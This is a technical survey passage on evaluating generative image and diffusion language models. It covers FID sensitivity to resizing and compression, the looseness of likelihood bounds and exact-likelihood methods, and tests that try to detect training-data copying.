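The evaluation code resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels before passing it to Inception. When an image is shrunk, each new pixel should be an average over a patch of the original, and the patch should be larger the more the image shrinks. Some widely used functions keep the patch at a fixed size and so skip most of the original pixels, which leaves jagged edges and false textures. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the standard FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow both did this.

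The way images are resized can change FID. When the same face photographs were shrunk from 1,024 pixels across to 299, once with PyTorch's method and once with a correct one, the FID between the two versions was 4.36 instead of zero. For faces generated by StyleGAN2, FID was 2.98 when both real and generated images were resized correctly, and 7.45 when PyTorch's method was used for the generated images only. A developer can easily make this mistake by downloading reference statistics that someone else computed with different code.

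Resizing both sets of images with the same faulty method avoids the mismatch but hides real differences between them. FID for the same StyleGAN2 faces was then 2.75, slightly lower than with correct resizing. For a collection of faces from paintings, FID fell from 65.3 with correct resizing to 57.5 with the faulty method.

The file format also matters. JPEG files save space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel-wide photographs of real faces at JPEG quality 75, a common default, the FID between the compressed and uncompressed versions was about 21. That is about seven times the FID of a strong face generator, even though the two versions looked the same. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, by contrast, changed FID by less than 0.01.

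Compressing generated images can also improve FID. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches that the dataset's creators had stored as JPEG files. Saving the generated churches at JPEG quality 87 lowered their FID from 4.00 to 3.48, a 13% improvement and ten times the 1.3% threshold. The model itself was no better, although the lower FID was arguably correct, since the reference photographs contained compression artifacts that the model had not fully learned to reproduce.

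These effects do not shrink with more images or more training runs, and they can change which model a developer selects. When Parmar and colleagues compared several versions of StyleGAN2 trained on 2,000 faces, the ranking depended on the resizing method. They released a program, clean-fid, that resizes images correctly and includes statistics for common reference sets.

### What to report with an FID

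A report of an FID should state exactly which images the reference set contains, how many there are, and how the developer cropped and resized them. Publishing the statistics file is better still. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) lists the source of the reference statistics for every evaluation, including those its researchers rebuilt from training sets of 25,000 to 1,281,167 images because no statistics were available. The number of reference images matters because a small set adds its own sampling error, which extrapolating to unlimited generated images does not remove.

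Developers should report the number of generated images together with the code used to compute FID. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the usual practice for ImageNet, comparing 50,000 generated images with the full training set and using the same Inception features and reference statistics as earlier work. If the developer names the program and its version, readers can also find out how it resized the images. The developer should add the file format if the images were saved before scoring. Anyone who reports an extrapolated score should also give the ordinary FID, since most earlier results don't include an extrapolated score.

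Readers need to know the guidance strength and how the developer chose it. In the SiT experiments, changing the guidance strength by 0.05 changed FID about as much as drawing a new set of samples did. If the developer chose the strength that gave the lowest FID, the score is not comparable with one from a strength fixed in advance.

Finally, the report should say how many training runs there were, whether the score is an average or the best result, and how the developer chose the checkpoint (the saved version of the network). For example, *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* says that one network was scored after 480,000 steps because its FID was slightly lower than at 500,000. As with held-out likelihood, choosing the best of several scores makes the result slightly optimistic.

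A single training run can still be enough when the difference is large. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* reports that its method lowered FID from 43.6 to 13.2 when generating images in four steps. Variation of the size seen in the SiT networks could not explain that drop. Confirming a gain of 0.1 at an FID of 15 would require repeated training runs of both models.

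## Why many likelihoods are only bounds, and what the gap can hide

An FID estimated from a finite set of images is usually too high, but generating more images reduces the error. Most of the NLLs that developers publish for diffusion models and variational autoencoders are upper bounds on the true NLL, so they also err on the high side. More test images do not shrink the gap between the bound and the true NLL, because that gap depends on the model and on how the evaluator scores it.

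### The variational bound

Variational autoencoders and diffusion models both generate data through hidden variables, z. In a variational autoencoder z is the hidden code, and in a diffusion model it is the series of noisy versions that lead to the image. For an image x, the evaluator chooses a distribution r(z|x) that concentrates on plausible values of z, instead of averaging over every z that could have produced x. This distribution, called the approximate posterior, stands in for the true posterior q(z|x), which is the model's own distribution of z given x.

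For any z, q(x) equals q(x, z) ÷ q(z|x). Take logarithms, add and subtract log r(z|x), and average over values of z drawn from r:

log q(x) = E[log q(x, z) − log r(z|x)] + E[log r(z|x) − log q(z|x)].

The first average is the variational bound, or ELBO (evidence lower bound), which the evaluator can estimate. The second is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior r to the true posterior, which is usually impossible to compute. This divergence is never negative, so the negative ELBO is an upper bound on the NLL. The bound equals the NLL only if r is the true posterior.

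A small model shows the size of the gap. Let z be standard normal, and let x be normal with mean z and variance 1. Then x on its own is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so at x = 1 the NLL is

½ ln(4π) + ¼ = 1.516 nats.

The true posterior has mean x/2 and variance ½. Suppose that the evaluator gets the mean right but uses a variance of 1. The KL between the two is then

½(2 − 1 − ln 2) = 0.153 nats,

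and the bound is 1.669. An evaluator who corrected the variance would improve the score by 0.153 nats without touching the model.

The gap therefore depends on the choice of r and on the true posterior, which differs between models. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) conclude that ELBO comparisons are unreliable between models whose hidden variables have different structures.

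### What one can infer from a bound

Take two models scored in bits per dimension:

| | True NLL | Gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.00 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| Model B | 3.05 | 0.02 | 3.07 |

Model B has the better published score even though Model A is the better model. Differences of this size do decide comparisons. Ho, Jain and Abbeel trained networks with two weightings of the denoising loss and got bounds only 0.05 apart, which doesn't establish which network had the lower NLL.

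If a held-out bound is 3.07, the held-out NLL is at most 3.07, apart from sampling error. But a bound of 5 could come from a bad model or from an excellent model with a loose bound. The NLL is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence, so slack raises the bound just as extra divergence would.

If a diffusion model's bound is lower than the exact NLL of an autoregressive model on the same data, the diffusion model has the lower NLL. A higher bound is inconclusive.

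The difference between two bounds can also mislead when both come from the same model. Suppose the bound is 2.90 on the training set and 3.10 on the held-out set, a difference of 0.20. If the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, the NLLs are 2.75 and 3.05, and the model overfits by 0.30. If the gaps are 0.02 and 0.20, the NLLs are 2.88 and 2.90, and it overfits by only 0.02. In a variational autoencoder, the network that supplies r also learned from the training images, so its approximation may well be worse on new ones. The difference between the bounds would then exaggerate the overfitting.

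Showing that a model fits badly requires a lower bound on its NLL. *Thermodynamic Performance Limits for Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2025) derives one and compares it with likelihoods from 50 training runs. The distance between the two tended to grow as the NLL got worse, so the bound was least informative for bad models, which are the ones it is needed to identify.

### The denoising loss as a bound

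In a diffusion model, r is the process that adds the noise. Song et al. (2021) and Kingma et al. (2021) showed that a suitably weighted denoising loss then bounds the NLL. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) derives this bound for RePlaid, a language model that adds Gaussian noise to vectors representing tokens.

Consider one small sampling step, from a noisy image to a slightly cleaner one. Given the original image x₀, the correct distribution for this step is a known Gaussian. The model uses the same Gaussian but puts its guess D in place of x₀. The two Gaussians have equal variance, so the KL between them depends only on the distance between their means. It comes to half the squared error of the guess, multiplied by the increase in the signal-to-noise ratio s = 1/σ². Over many tiny steps these amounts add up to

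½ ∫ E‖D(y, σ) − x₀‖² ds.

The full bound has two more terms, one for each end of the process. A reconstruction term covers the last step, from the least noisy version to the data, and a prior term measures any mismatch between the noisiest version and the pure noise that sampling starts from.

The bound therefore requires equal weight on every unit of s. Developers often train with other weights, such as Ho and colleagues' simplified ones, because the images look better. Suppose that, with equal weights, one model has a loss of 1.9 bits per dimension at low noise and 1.5 at high noise, and another has 2.2 and 1.3. Their bounds are 3.4 and 3.5. If a developer halves the weight on low noise, the totals become 2.45 and 2.40, which reverses the order of the models, and neither total is a bound on the NLL.

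Several recent language models with continuous noise train instead on cross-entropy, the average of minus the log-probability that the denoiser gives to the correct tokens at each noise level. This average is not a bound on the NLL either. When Yang and colleagues added it to RePlaid's loss, the model's bound on perplexity rose from 22.1 to 26.1. (Perplexity is e raised to the NLL per token, so lower is better.)

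The correctly weighted loss can equal the NLL, but only under strict conditions. When s increases slightly, the information that the noisy version carries about x₀ grows by half that increase times the squared error of the best possible guess, by a theorem that Yang and colleagues also use. As s goes from zero to infinity, the noisy version comes to determine a discrete x₀ completely, so these gains add up to the entropy of the data. In the two-value example, the weighted loss of the tanh denoiser adds up to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the entropy of a coin toss. The average NLL lies between the entropy and the bound, so all three are equal here. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) bases its likelihood estimates for images on an exact relation of this kind.

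A trained denoiser is not perfect. If D* is the best possible guess, using D instead adds

½ ∫ E‖D − D*‖² ds

to the average bound. The KL divergence from the data to the model can't exceed this amount, but it can be smaller, because errors at different noise levels may partly cancel in the finished samples. The difference is the gap. RePlaid also has to meet another condition, because its last step chooses every token independently. Even with a perfect denoiser, its bound is tight only if the least noisy version leaves almost no doubt about how the tokens go together.

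### Text revealed in random order

Many diffusion language models hide tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. To train these masked diffusion models, developers blank out each token with probability t and have the network predict the missing ones. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the likelihood bound as the cross-entropy loss on the blanks, weighted by 1/t and averaged over all t between 0 and 1. With this weight, the loss is a valid bound.

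Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, explain the same bound in terms of order. A masked model can fill in a text in any order, and the bound is the average NLL over all orders in which it could reveal the tokens one at a time. Take the two-word text "New York", and suppose that an imperfect network gives these probabilities:

| Order | First word | Second word | Whole text | NLL in nats |
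|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New", then "York" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| "York", then "New" | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The bound is 3.454, the average of the last column. A sampler that picks the order at random generates the text with probability 0.035, the average of 0.05 and 0.02, so the text's actual NLL is 3.352. The gap of 0.102 exists because the bound averages logarithms, while the sampler averages probabilities. The gap disappears if the text has the same probability in every order. This would be true for a perfect network, because its predictions would all come from one distribution, and the product of the conditional probabilities would be the same in any order.

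In practice, developers usually reveal tokens by a fixed rule, such as most confident prediction first, rather than in random order, because this produces better text. A fixed rule also makes the exact likelihood computable, because only one order is possible for any given text. Turok and colleagues compute it by replaying the generation. At each step, their method applies the rule to find the next position, records the probability that the network gives to the true token, and reveals that token. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the exact log-likelihood. This takes one run of the network per step.

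But this is the likelihood of a different sampler from the one the bound describes. In the example, a left-to-right rule has an NLL of 2.996, which is 0.458 below the bound. Only 0.102 of that difference is slack in the bound, and the other 0.356 comes from using a better order. A right-to-left rule would have an NLL of 3.912, which is above the bound, because the bound applies only to the random sampler.

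*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) calls the masked bound tight in practice, while Turok and colleagues call it loose. For the masked model MDLM on web text, they report a perplexity bound of 22.98 and an exact perplexity of 21.86 with a confidence rule. The difference is 0.05 nats per token, or about 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound may be tight enough for a training objective but too loose to rank models that differ by a few hundredths of a nat per token.

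Even the bound takes many model runs to estimate, because it is an average over masking rates. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) finds that an accurate estimate needs at least 256 masking rates, whereas an autoregressive model scores a text in a single run.

### Importance weighting

An evaluator can tighten a variational bound by drawing several values of z and averaging before taking the logarithm. The importance-weighted bound, introduced by Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov in 2015, is

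E[ log (1/K) Σ q(x, zₖ) ÷ r(zₖ|x) ],

where z₁ to z_K are independent draws from r. Each ratio is an unbiased estimate of q(x). With K = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. As K grows, the average of the ratios settles down to q(x), and the gap closes roughly in proportion to 1/K. In the small Gaussian model, ten draws reduce it from 0.153 nats to about 0.008.

The method works this well there because r is already close to the true posterior. If draws from r rarely include the values of z that contribute most to the likelihood, a few draws dominate the average and the bound improves slowly as K grows. A tight bound can then require an impractically large K.

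### Likelihood from the probability flow

The probability flow ODE offers a way to get a density without a variational bound. Run the flow from an image x to its noise x_T, and keep track of how much it stretches or squeezes the space around the image on the way. Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, give the formula

log q(x) = log q_T(x_T) + ∫ Tr(∂v/∂x) dt,

where v is the velocity of the flow, q_T is the density of the starting noise, and the integral runs from the image to the noise. The trace is positive where the flow spreads points apart. Points that spread apart on the way to the noise must have been close together to begin with, which means a higher density.

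With an exact solver and an exact trace, the ODE likelihood is the model's true density, but only if the model generates with the deterministic sampler. The variational bound applies to the random sampler. Unless the network is perfect, the two samplers produce different distributions, so an ODE likelihood below the ELBO's bound does not measure how loose that bound is.

The exact trace is also slow to compute, because it needs a separate differentiation for every dimension. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* that one exact trace takes over half an hour for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose latents have 16,384 dimensions, and the integral needs a trace at every step. They also object that differentiating the learned score comes with no guarantee of accuracy. This matters for estimating the density of the data, but the derivative of the learned network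 is the right one for computing the density of the model itself.

Evaluators therefore usually estimate the trace with random vectors. If each entry of n is randomly +1 or −1, nᵀAn equals the trace of the matrix A on average. For a 2-by-2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, the estimate is 3 when the two entries of n agree and 1 when they differ, which averages to the trace, 2.

This noise can be large for a single item. Jagwani and colleagues compared the estimate with the exact trace on a model of 26-dimensional astronomical measurements. With one random vector, the errors in the log-likelihood had a standard deviation of 6.12. Using eight vectors reduced it to 2.14 but took longer than the exact calculation.

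Averaging over a test set removes most of the noise. On 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, the estimated NLL was 3.403 bits per dimension with one random vector and 3.402 with two. Jagwani and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the trace, which was seven times as fast. With this network, the estimate was 3.428 on CIFAR-10, and 3.856 instead of 3.783 on small ImageNet images. Such a shortcut can overestimate or underestimate the NLL, and an error of 0.07 bits per dimension is larger than many published differences between models.

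For text, the flow gives a density for the vectors that represent the tokens, not a probability for the tokens themselves. An evaluator has to average over the vectors that could stand for a given text, which brings back a bound and the option of importance weighting. Yang and colleagues did this with RePlaid and with LangFlow, another language model with continuous noise, on 1,024 passages of web text:

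| Perplexity | RePlaid | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, one draw per text | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Flow, 32 draws per text | 22.1 | 29.2 |
| Variational bound for the random sampler, full test set | 22.1 | 32.2 |

Increasing the number of draws from one to 32 lowered the NLL per token by 0.06 nats for RePlaid and 0.13 for LangFlow, so the first row understates LangFlow more than RePlaid. Some of this drop may be an artifact. Yang and colleagues estimated each trace with a single random vector, and importance weighting exponentiates the result before averaging. If the noise in a logarithm averages zero, the exponential is too large on average, so with many draws the score may look better than the true likelihood. Their checks of the trace estimate used only one draw, where this problem does not arise.

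The solver adds a smaller error. Doubling the number of steps raised RePlaid's one-draw perplexity from 23.5 to 23.9.

A mistake in the code had a far larger effect. Both models feed their own previous guess back into the network, and that guess changes whenever the noisy text changes. LangFlow's evaluation program held the guess fixed while measuring the trace, so it left out a term and computed the trace of a different flow. LangFlow's perplexity was 24.9 with this program and 33.3 with the missing term restored. The uncorrected figure would have put LangFlow slightly ahead of Duo, a discrete diffusion model with a bound of 25.2, instead of far behind it. With the same mistake, RePlaid scored 15.5, below an autoregressive model's 17.5, a result that Yang and colleagues considered implausible.

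### Whole-number pixels

Image models with continuous densities have one more gap, even when the ODE calculation is exact. It comes from dequantization, which adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to whole-number pixel values before scoring. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-density over the noise is at most log Q(x), where Q(x) is the total probability that the density assigns to all the noisy versions of a stored image x. Q is a proper model of whole-number images, so the average is a lower bound on that model's log-likelihood.

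Suppose that for some pixel the density is 1.5 on the lower half of the unit interval and 0.5 on the upper half. The total probability is 1, so the NLL under Q is 0 bits for this pixel. The benchmark would record the average of −log₂ 1.5 and −log₂ 0.5, which is 0.21 bits. The gap is zero only if the density is flat across each unit interval. For a diffusion model scored with the ELBO, this gap adds to the variational gap. Both raise the reported NLL, so it is still a valid upper bound.

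Evaluators must also account for how pixel values are scaled. Jagwani and colleagues' network uses values between −1 and 1, which puts neighboring gray levels about 1/128 apart, so the researchers add log₂ 128 = 7 bits per dimension. Without this correction, their CIFAR-10 score would be −3.6, and a negative score is impossible when a model assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values.

### Estimates from generated samples

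Some models provide only samples, with no density or likelihood bound. Evaluators have used Parzen windows to estimate likelihoods for these models, but on MNIST this method gave a k-means model a higher score than the true distribution.

The k-means model stores 10,000 cluster centers and generates one of them at random. Almost no test digit matches a center exactly, so the model's true log-likelihood on the test set is minus infinity. But a Parzen window estimate blurs the model's samples with small Gaussians before computing the likelihood. Each center is an average of similar digits, so it probably lies closer to a new digit than a randomly chosen real one does. Blurred centers can therefore give the test set a higher estimated likelihood than the same number of blurred real digits. With enough samples and narrow enough Gaussians, the true distribution would score highest, but Theis and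 colleagues found that the number of samples required was infeasible even for image patches of 6 by 6 pixels.

Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014), in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, avoid the arbitrary blur by drawing values of the hidden variables from the model and averaging the probability of the test item given each. On average, the logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and it converges to the true value as the number of samples grows. For a tiny network whose exact log-likelihood was −180.24, 30,000 samples gave an estimate of −180.71.

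For realistic networks, the bound was so loose that it reversed the ranking. Bengio and colleagues compared it with annealed importance sampling, which estimates a likelihood by moving gradually from a simple distribution to the model's own. On black-and-white MNIST digits, the log-likelihoods were as follows (higher is better):

| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Bound from 150,000 samples |
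|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | −57 | −325 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | −64.1 | −170 |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | −76.5 | −132 |

Bengio and colleagues attribute the looseness to the way these models generate each sample by modifying the one before. A well-trained model concentrates on separate clusters of digits and seldom crosses from one to another, so a better model explores less in the same number of steps and gets a looser bound. Annealed importance sampling tends to overestimate the likelihood, so the true gaps may be smaller than those in the table, but this bias is unlikely to account for most of a gap of 56 to 268 nats.

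Researchers often evaluate diffusion language models by generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of their generated text under a separate reference model, usually GPT-2 Large. This scores the model's own output rather than the probability it gives to real text, so it doesn't estimate held-out likelihood. Pynadath and colleagues show that the logarithm of generative perplexity is the KL divergence from the generated text to the reference model plus the entropy of the generated text. A developer can therefore lower generative perplexity by making the output less varied. If the entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and the divergence stays the same, generative perplexity falls by 26%. In their comparison of three models, small changes in temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, reversed the ranking. They recommend comparing models over a range of temperatures, at equal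 entropy.

### Whether the gaps change published rankings

The most useful measurements for masked language models come from Turok and colleagues, who scored five models on web text (OpenWebText) and shuffled news sentences (LM1B), using both the usual bound and the exact likelihood under a confidence rule. BD3-LM generates text in blocks, and the number given with it is the block size in tokens.

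| Perplexity | Web text, bound | Web text, exact | News, bound | News, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD3-LM, 4 | 20.73 | 19.73 | 28.23 | 26.97 |
| BD3-LM, 8 | 21.68 | 20.37 | 29.83 | 27.85 |
| BD3-LM, 16 | 22.27 | 20.76 | 30.60 | 28.39 |
| MDLM | 22.98 | 21.86 | 31.78 | 29.03 |
| SEDD | 24.10 | 22.58 | 32.68 | 31.51 |

The order of the five is the same in every column, which is reassuring, but on the news sentences the bound puts MDLM only 0.03 nats per token ahead of SEDD. Exact scoring lowers MDLM's NLL by 0.09 and SEDD's by 0.04. If these corrections had been swapped, SEDD would have ranked ahead of MDLM.

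Comparisons between different kinds of diffusion model are less reliable. Yang and colleagues report perplexity bounds on web text of 22.1 for RePlaid and 23.1 for MDLM, a difference of 0.04 nats per token. They claim only the best bound for RePlaid. Turok and colleagues report nearly the same bound for MDLM, 22.98, but an exact perplexity of 21.86, which is below RePlaid's bound. RePlaid's exact perplexity could be lower still, so we don't know which model has the lower perplexity.

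An autoregressive model's likelihood is exact, so any slack in a diffusion model's bound makes the diffusion model look worse by comparison. A masked diffusion model appears to need 15.9 times as much training computation to match an autoregressive one when scored by its bound, but 9.4 times when scored exactly. A small correction to the loss has this large an effect because loss falls slowly with computation. The autoregressive models still score better. On Lambada, a set of narrative passages, exact scoring lowers the perplexity of the masked model LLaDA-8B from 39.0 to 36.0, while Llama 3, an autoregressive model of similar size, has a perplexity of 32.4.

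The gap can also differ between texts scored by the same model. To answer a multiple-choice question with a language model, an evaluator can pick the answer with the highest likelihood. When Turok and colleagues replaced the bound with the exact likelihood, LLaDA-8B became more accurate on all six tests, by up to 9.7 percentage points. The average gain was 2.5 or 4.2 points, depending on the rule for revealing tokens. Some of the gain probably comes from revealing tokens in a better order rather than from removing the gap, but either way, some wrong answers scored higher than the right ones under the bound.

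## Whether these scores can tell copying from generalizing

Developers usually compute ImageNet FID against the training set. A generator that stored the 1,281,167 training images and returned each of them once would have an FID of 0, because its output would have exactly the same feature mean and covariance as the reference. The 50,000 real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the same reference, so the copies score better than new real photographs.

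Using the validation photographs as the reference only partly solves the problem. FD is symmetric, so the copier's FID is then 1.68. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, with DINOv2 features and the test images as the reference. A "copycat" that returned training images had a lower Fréchet distance than the best generators available.

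The copier's distribution is the training set, so any distance between the two is 0, including the exact 2-Wasserstein distance. The Gaussian summary therefore does not cause the copier's perfect score. Comparing its output more precisely with held-out images would not reveal the copying either, because the training images are random draws from the data distribution, just as the held-out images are. A generator that returns each training image once produces a random sample of photographs, as a perfect generator would. No score computed only from that output and the held-out images can distinguish the two generators.

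An evaluator can catch the copier only with the training images or with enough output to notice repeats. If the copier picks its images at random, 50,000 samples contain about 976 repeated pairs on average. A search for exact repeats would miss these pairs if the copier altered each copy slightly.

A large training set is also very close to the data distribution when the comparison is coarse, as it is with FID. FID's sampling bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the bias can hardly exceed their FID of 1.68, so for the training set, which is 26 times as large, it should be below 0.07. A model that copied the training set would therefore get an almost perfect FID even when compared with unlimited held-out photographs.

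### Why held-out likelihood catches a pure copier

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, start from a model that places a Gaussian of width σ on each of n training examples:

q_σ(x) = (1/n) Σ N(x; xᵢ, σ²I).

As σ shrinks, the samples become exact copies and the likelihood of the training examples grows without limit.

Suppose the training set contains 50,000 thumbnails, σ is one gray level, and a held-out thumbnail typically differs from the closest training thumbnail by 40 gray levels per value. The NLL is then about 1.3 bits per dimension on the training set, an excellent score, but about 1,155 on held-out thumbnails. Raising σ to 40, the best choice for them, lowers the held-out NLL to about 7.4, barely better than the 8 bits of a model that gives every thumbnail the same probability. A pure copier therefore has a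 poor held-out likelihood at any σ.

The Fréchet distance does not respond in this way. Meehan and colleagues varied σ from 0.001 to 10 on two-dimensional points forming two half-moons, and measured the distance between the samples and the training points. For every σ below the one with the best held-out likelihood, the distance was effectively the same, although the samples ranged from new points to near-exact copies. This follows from the formula, because Gaussian noise adds σ² to each variance, which makes little difference once σ² is small compared with the variance of the data.

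Held-out likelihood does not detect copying in a model that mixes copies of training examples with samples from a good model. Theis and colleagues describe such a mixture, in which 99% of the samples are copies. Its FID against the training set is also close to 0, so a developer could report excellent results on both scores for a model that almost always copies.

An exact training likelihood would reveal such a model if its copies were exact, but a bound on the likelihood may not. Meehan and colleagues trained variational autoencoders of increasing width on MNIST. The wider networks generated digits closer to the training digits, yet the difference between the training and held-out evidence lower bounds (ELBOs) showed no corresponding change. They suggest this may be because the ELBO is only a bound.

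### Tests that look for copies

A more direct approach is to measure how close each generated image is to the training images. Probability flow distance can do this for a diffusion model, but other tests need only samples.

The simplest test for copying divides a generated image's distance to the nearest training image by its distance to the second nearest. A new image usually has several training images at about the same distance, so its ratio is close to 1. A copy is much closer to its original than to any other training image, so its ratio is much lower. Researchers commonly count an image as a copy if the ratio is below 1/3.

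This rule fails when the training set contains duplicates. If a photograph appears twice, a generated copy of it is equally close to both versions, so its ratio is near 1 and the rule counts it as new. Stein and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 has many duplicates and that models memorize mostly when the training set is small or contains repeated images, so the rule can miss the copies that are most likely to occur. In pixel space, it can also miss a copy shifted by two pixels.

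Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, propose an authenticity score. They treat each generated example as either a copy of a training example with a little noise added or a new invention. They find the training example closest to each generated one, and call the generated example unauthentic if it is at least as close to that training example as any other training example is. The score is the share of generated examples that are not unauthentic.

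They applied it to a 2020 competition in which 16 entrants synthesized records of intensive-care patients. The organizers judged the records by the accuracy of a predictive model trained on them. The winning entry only added Gaussian noise to real records, and it was among the least authentic.

But the test also rejects many new examples, and this can happen however large the training set is. If many training points are scattered at random along a line and a new point is added in the same way, the new point fails when it is closer to its nearest neighbor than that neighbor is to the next training point on its far side. The distance to the nearest neighbor is the smaller of two random gaps, one on each side of the new point, so it is less than the gap on the neighbor's far side two thirds of the time. A perfect generator would therefore have an authenticity of 1/3 here, not 1. This contradicts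 Alaa and colleagues' argument that such rejections become rare as the training set grows. They interpret a score of 0.4 for a generator of COVID-19 patient records as meaning that 60% of patients may have had information exposed, but a model that copied nobody could have a similar score.

The data-copying test of Meehan and colleagues avoids this mistake by using held-out data to establish what is normal:

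1. For each held-out example, find the distance to the closest training example. Do the same for each generated example.
2. Compare every held-out distance with every generated one, and count the pairs in which the generated example is farther away. If the model matches the data distribution, this should happen in about half of the pairs.
3. Convert the count into a number of standard deviations from one half. Strongly negative values indicate copying.

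With 1,000 examples of each kind, if the generated example is farther away in only 40% of pairs, the value is −7.7, which would almost never happen by chance.

This test can miss copying when a model also generates very bad images. If half of its images are copies and the other half lie far from everything, the generated image is farther away in half of the pairs and the test gives 0. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training data into clusters, run the test in each and average the results. Every cluster needs held-out images, and for one ImageNet class they had only 50, enough for three clusters. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) adds that a model may copy in regions too complex for the clustering to find, so the copies and the bad images still offset each other.

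### A likelihood built from samples

Jiralerspong and colleagues wanted one score that would get worse if images were bad, lacked variety or were copies. Their Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) constructs a density from the generated images and scores held-out images with it:

1. Extract features of the generated, training and held-out images.
2. Center a Gaussian on the features of each generated image.
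3. Choose the width of each Gaussian separately, so that together they give the training images the highest likelihood.
4. Compute the NLL of the held-out images, multiply it by 100 and divide by the number of features. Subtract a constant that makes the score of a perfect generator 0.

A generated copy lies almost exactly on a training image, so the best width for its Gaussian is close to zero. The Gaussian then covers only that image and contributes nothing to the likelihood of held-out images.

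Jiralerspong and colleagues tested whether FLD can reveal copying. They altered images from a strong CIFAR-10 generator, for instance by blurring or cropping them, and gradually replaced them with training images altered in the same way. The difference between FLD on the training set and on held-out images revealed the copying for every kind of alteration, though less clearly for large ones. The corresponding difference in Fréchet distance was small and erratic. The data-copying test missed the copies under the largest alterations and otherwise detected them only when they made up a considerable proportion of the set. Authenticity fell as copies were added, but it never classified a whole set as overfitted.

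FLD itself, as opposed to this difference, is like held-out likelihood in that it penalizes copying only weakly. If only a share s of the generated images are new, the density at a held-out image is multiplied by s, which adds 100·ln(1/s) divided by the number of features to FLD. With 1,024 features, replacing half of the images with copies adds only 0.07, and replacing 90% adds 0.22. Fewer new images also leave larger gaps between them, which raises FLD further. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that copying affected FLD less than poor quality or lack of variety did, except when every image was a copy.

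### Noise passes a test for copies

A test that looks only for copies can give bad images good scores. A generator that produces only static would pass the nearest-neighbor ratio test, because the two training images closest to each output are about equally far from it. It would also get a perfect authenticity score and a large positive value on the data-copying test.

Trained models show the same tendency. Jiralerspong and colleagues scored images from ImageNet models using DINOv2 features:

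| Model | FD (lower is better) | Authentic images | Data-copying test | FLD, training minus held-out | FLD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-Transformer | 212.99 | 86.1% | 125.5 | −0.53 | 11.55 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 150.27 | 84.1% | 98.7 | −0.40 | 8.46 |
| LDM | 82.42 | 69.2% | 33.6 | −0.74 | 3.41 |
| DiT-XL-2 | 62.42 | 65.8% | 22.6 | −0.99 | 1.98 |

RQ-Transformer looks the most original of the four by authenticity and the data-copying test, but it has the worst FD and FLD. DiT-XL-2 has the best FLD but also the largest difference between training and held-out images, which indicates some overfitting but not necessarily copying. Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying when they searched the output of ImageNet models. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's images reproduced a training image's content closely but with different pixels.

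Stein and colleagues also checked whether the tests respond to copying. Most of their CIFAR-10 models produced some exact copies, so they compared each test's results with the share of copies they had found. Authenticity did not track this share consistently, while the data-copying test usually moved in the right direction. But when they replaced the training set with test images, which the models could not have copied, both tests gave nearly the same results as before. They concluded that authenticity mostly reflects image quality and the data-copying test mostly reflects loss of variety. An early measure from the FLD project, the percentage of overfitted Gaussians, also tracked the copies poorly.

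Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with a calibrated pixel distance and inspecting the matches, although this is laborious and the threshold needs tuning. They did not design their search to find images pieced together from parts of several training images.

### FID, losses and copying during training

A score that responds to copying should change when a model starts to copy. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) tracked both the scores and copying during training. They reduced CelebA faces to 32 by 32 grayscale pixels and trained a network with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 faces, computed FID against 10,000 test faces, and counted copies with the 1/3 rule. They also measured the denoising loss on the training faces and on 2,048 held-out faces.

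FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set, and then stayed flat even as the share of copies rose. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would begin before the images became good.

The held-out loss, unlike FID, gave early warning of copying. It began to rise some time before copies appeared, while the training loss kept falling. The rise started later in proportion to the number of training images, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* found a similar delay on CIFAR-10.

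With 512 images per step, copying starts after 300 steps per training image, so the network has seen each face about 150,000 times by then, regardless of the size of the set. To test whether repetition alone determines when copying starts, Bonnaire and colleagues also trained with the whole set at every step, so that the number of steps equals the number of times the network has seen each image. Copying still began later for larger sets, which means that the network could see each image more times before it started copying.

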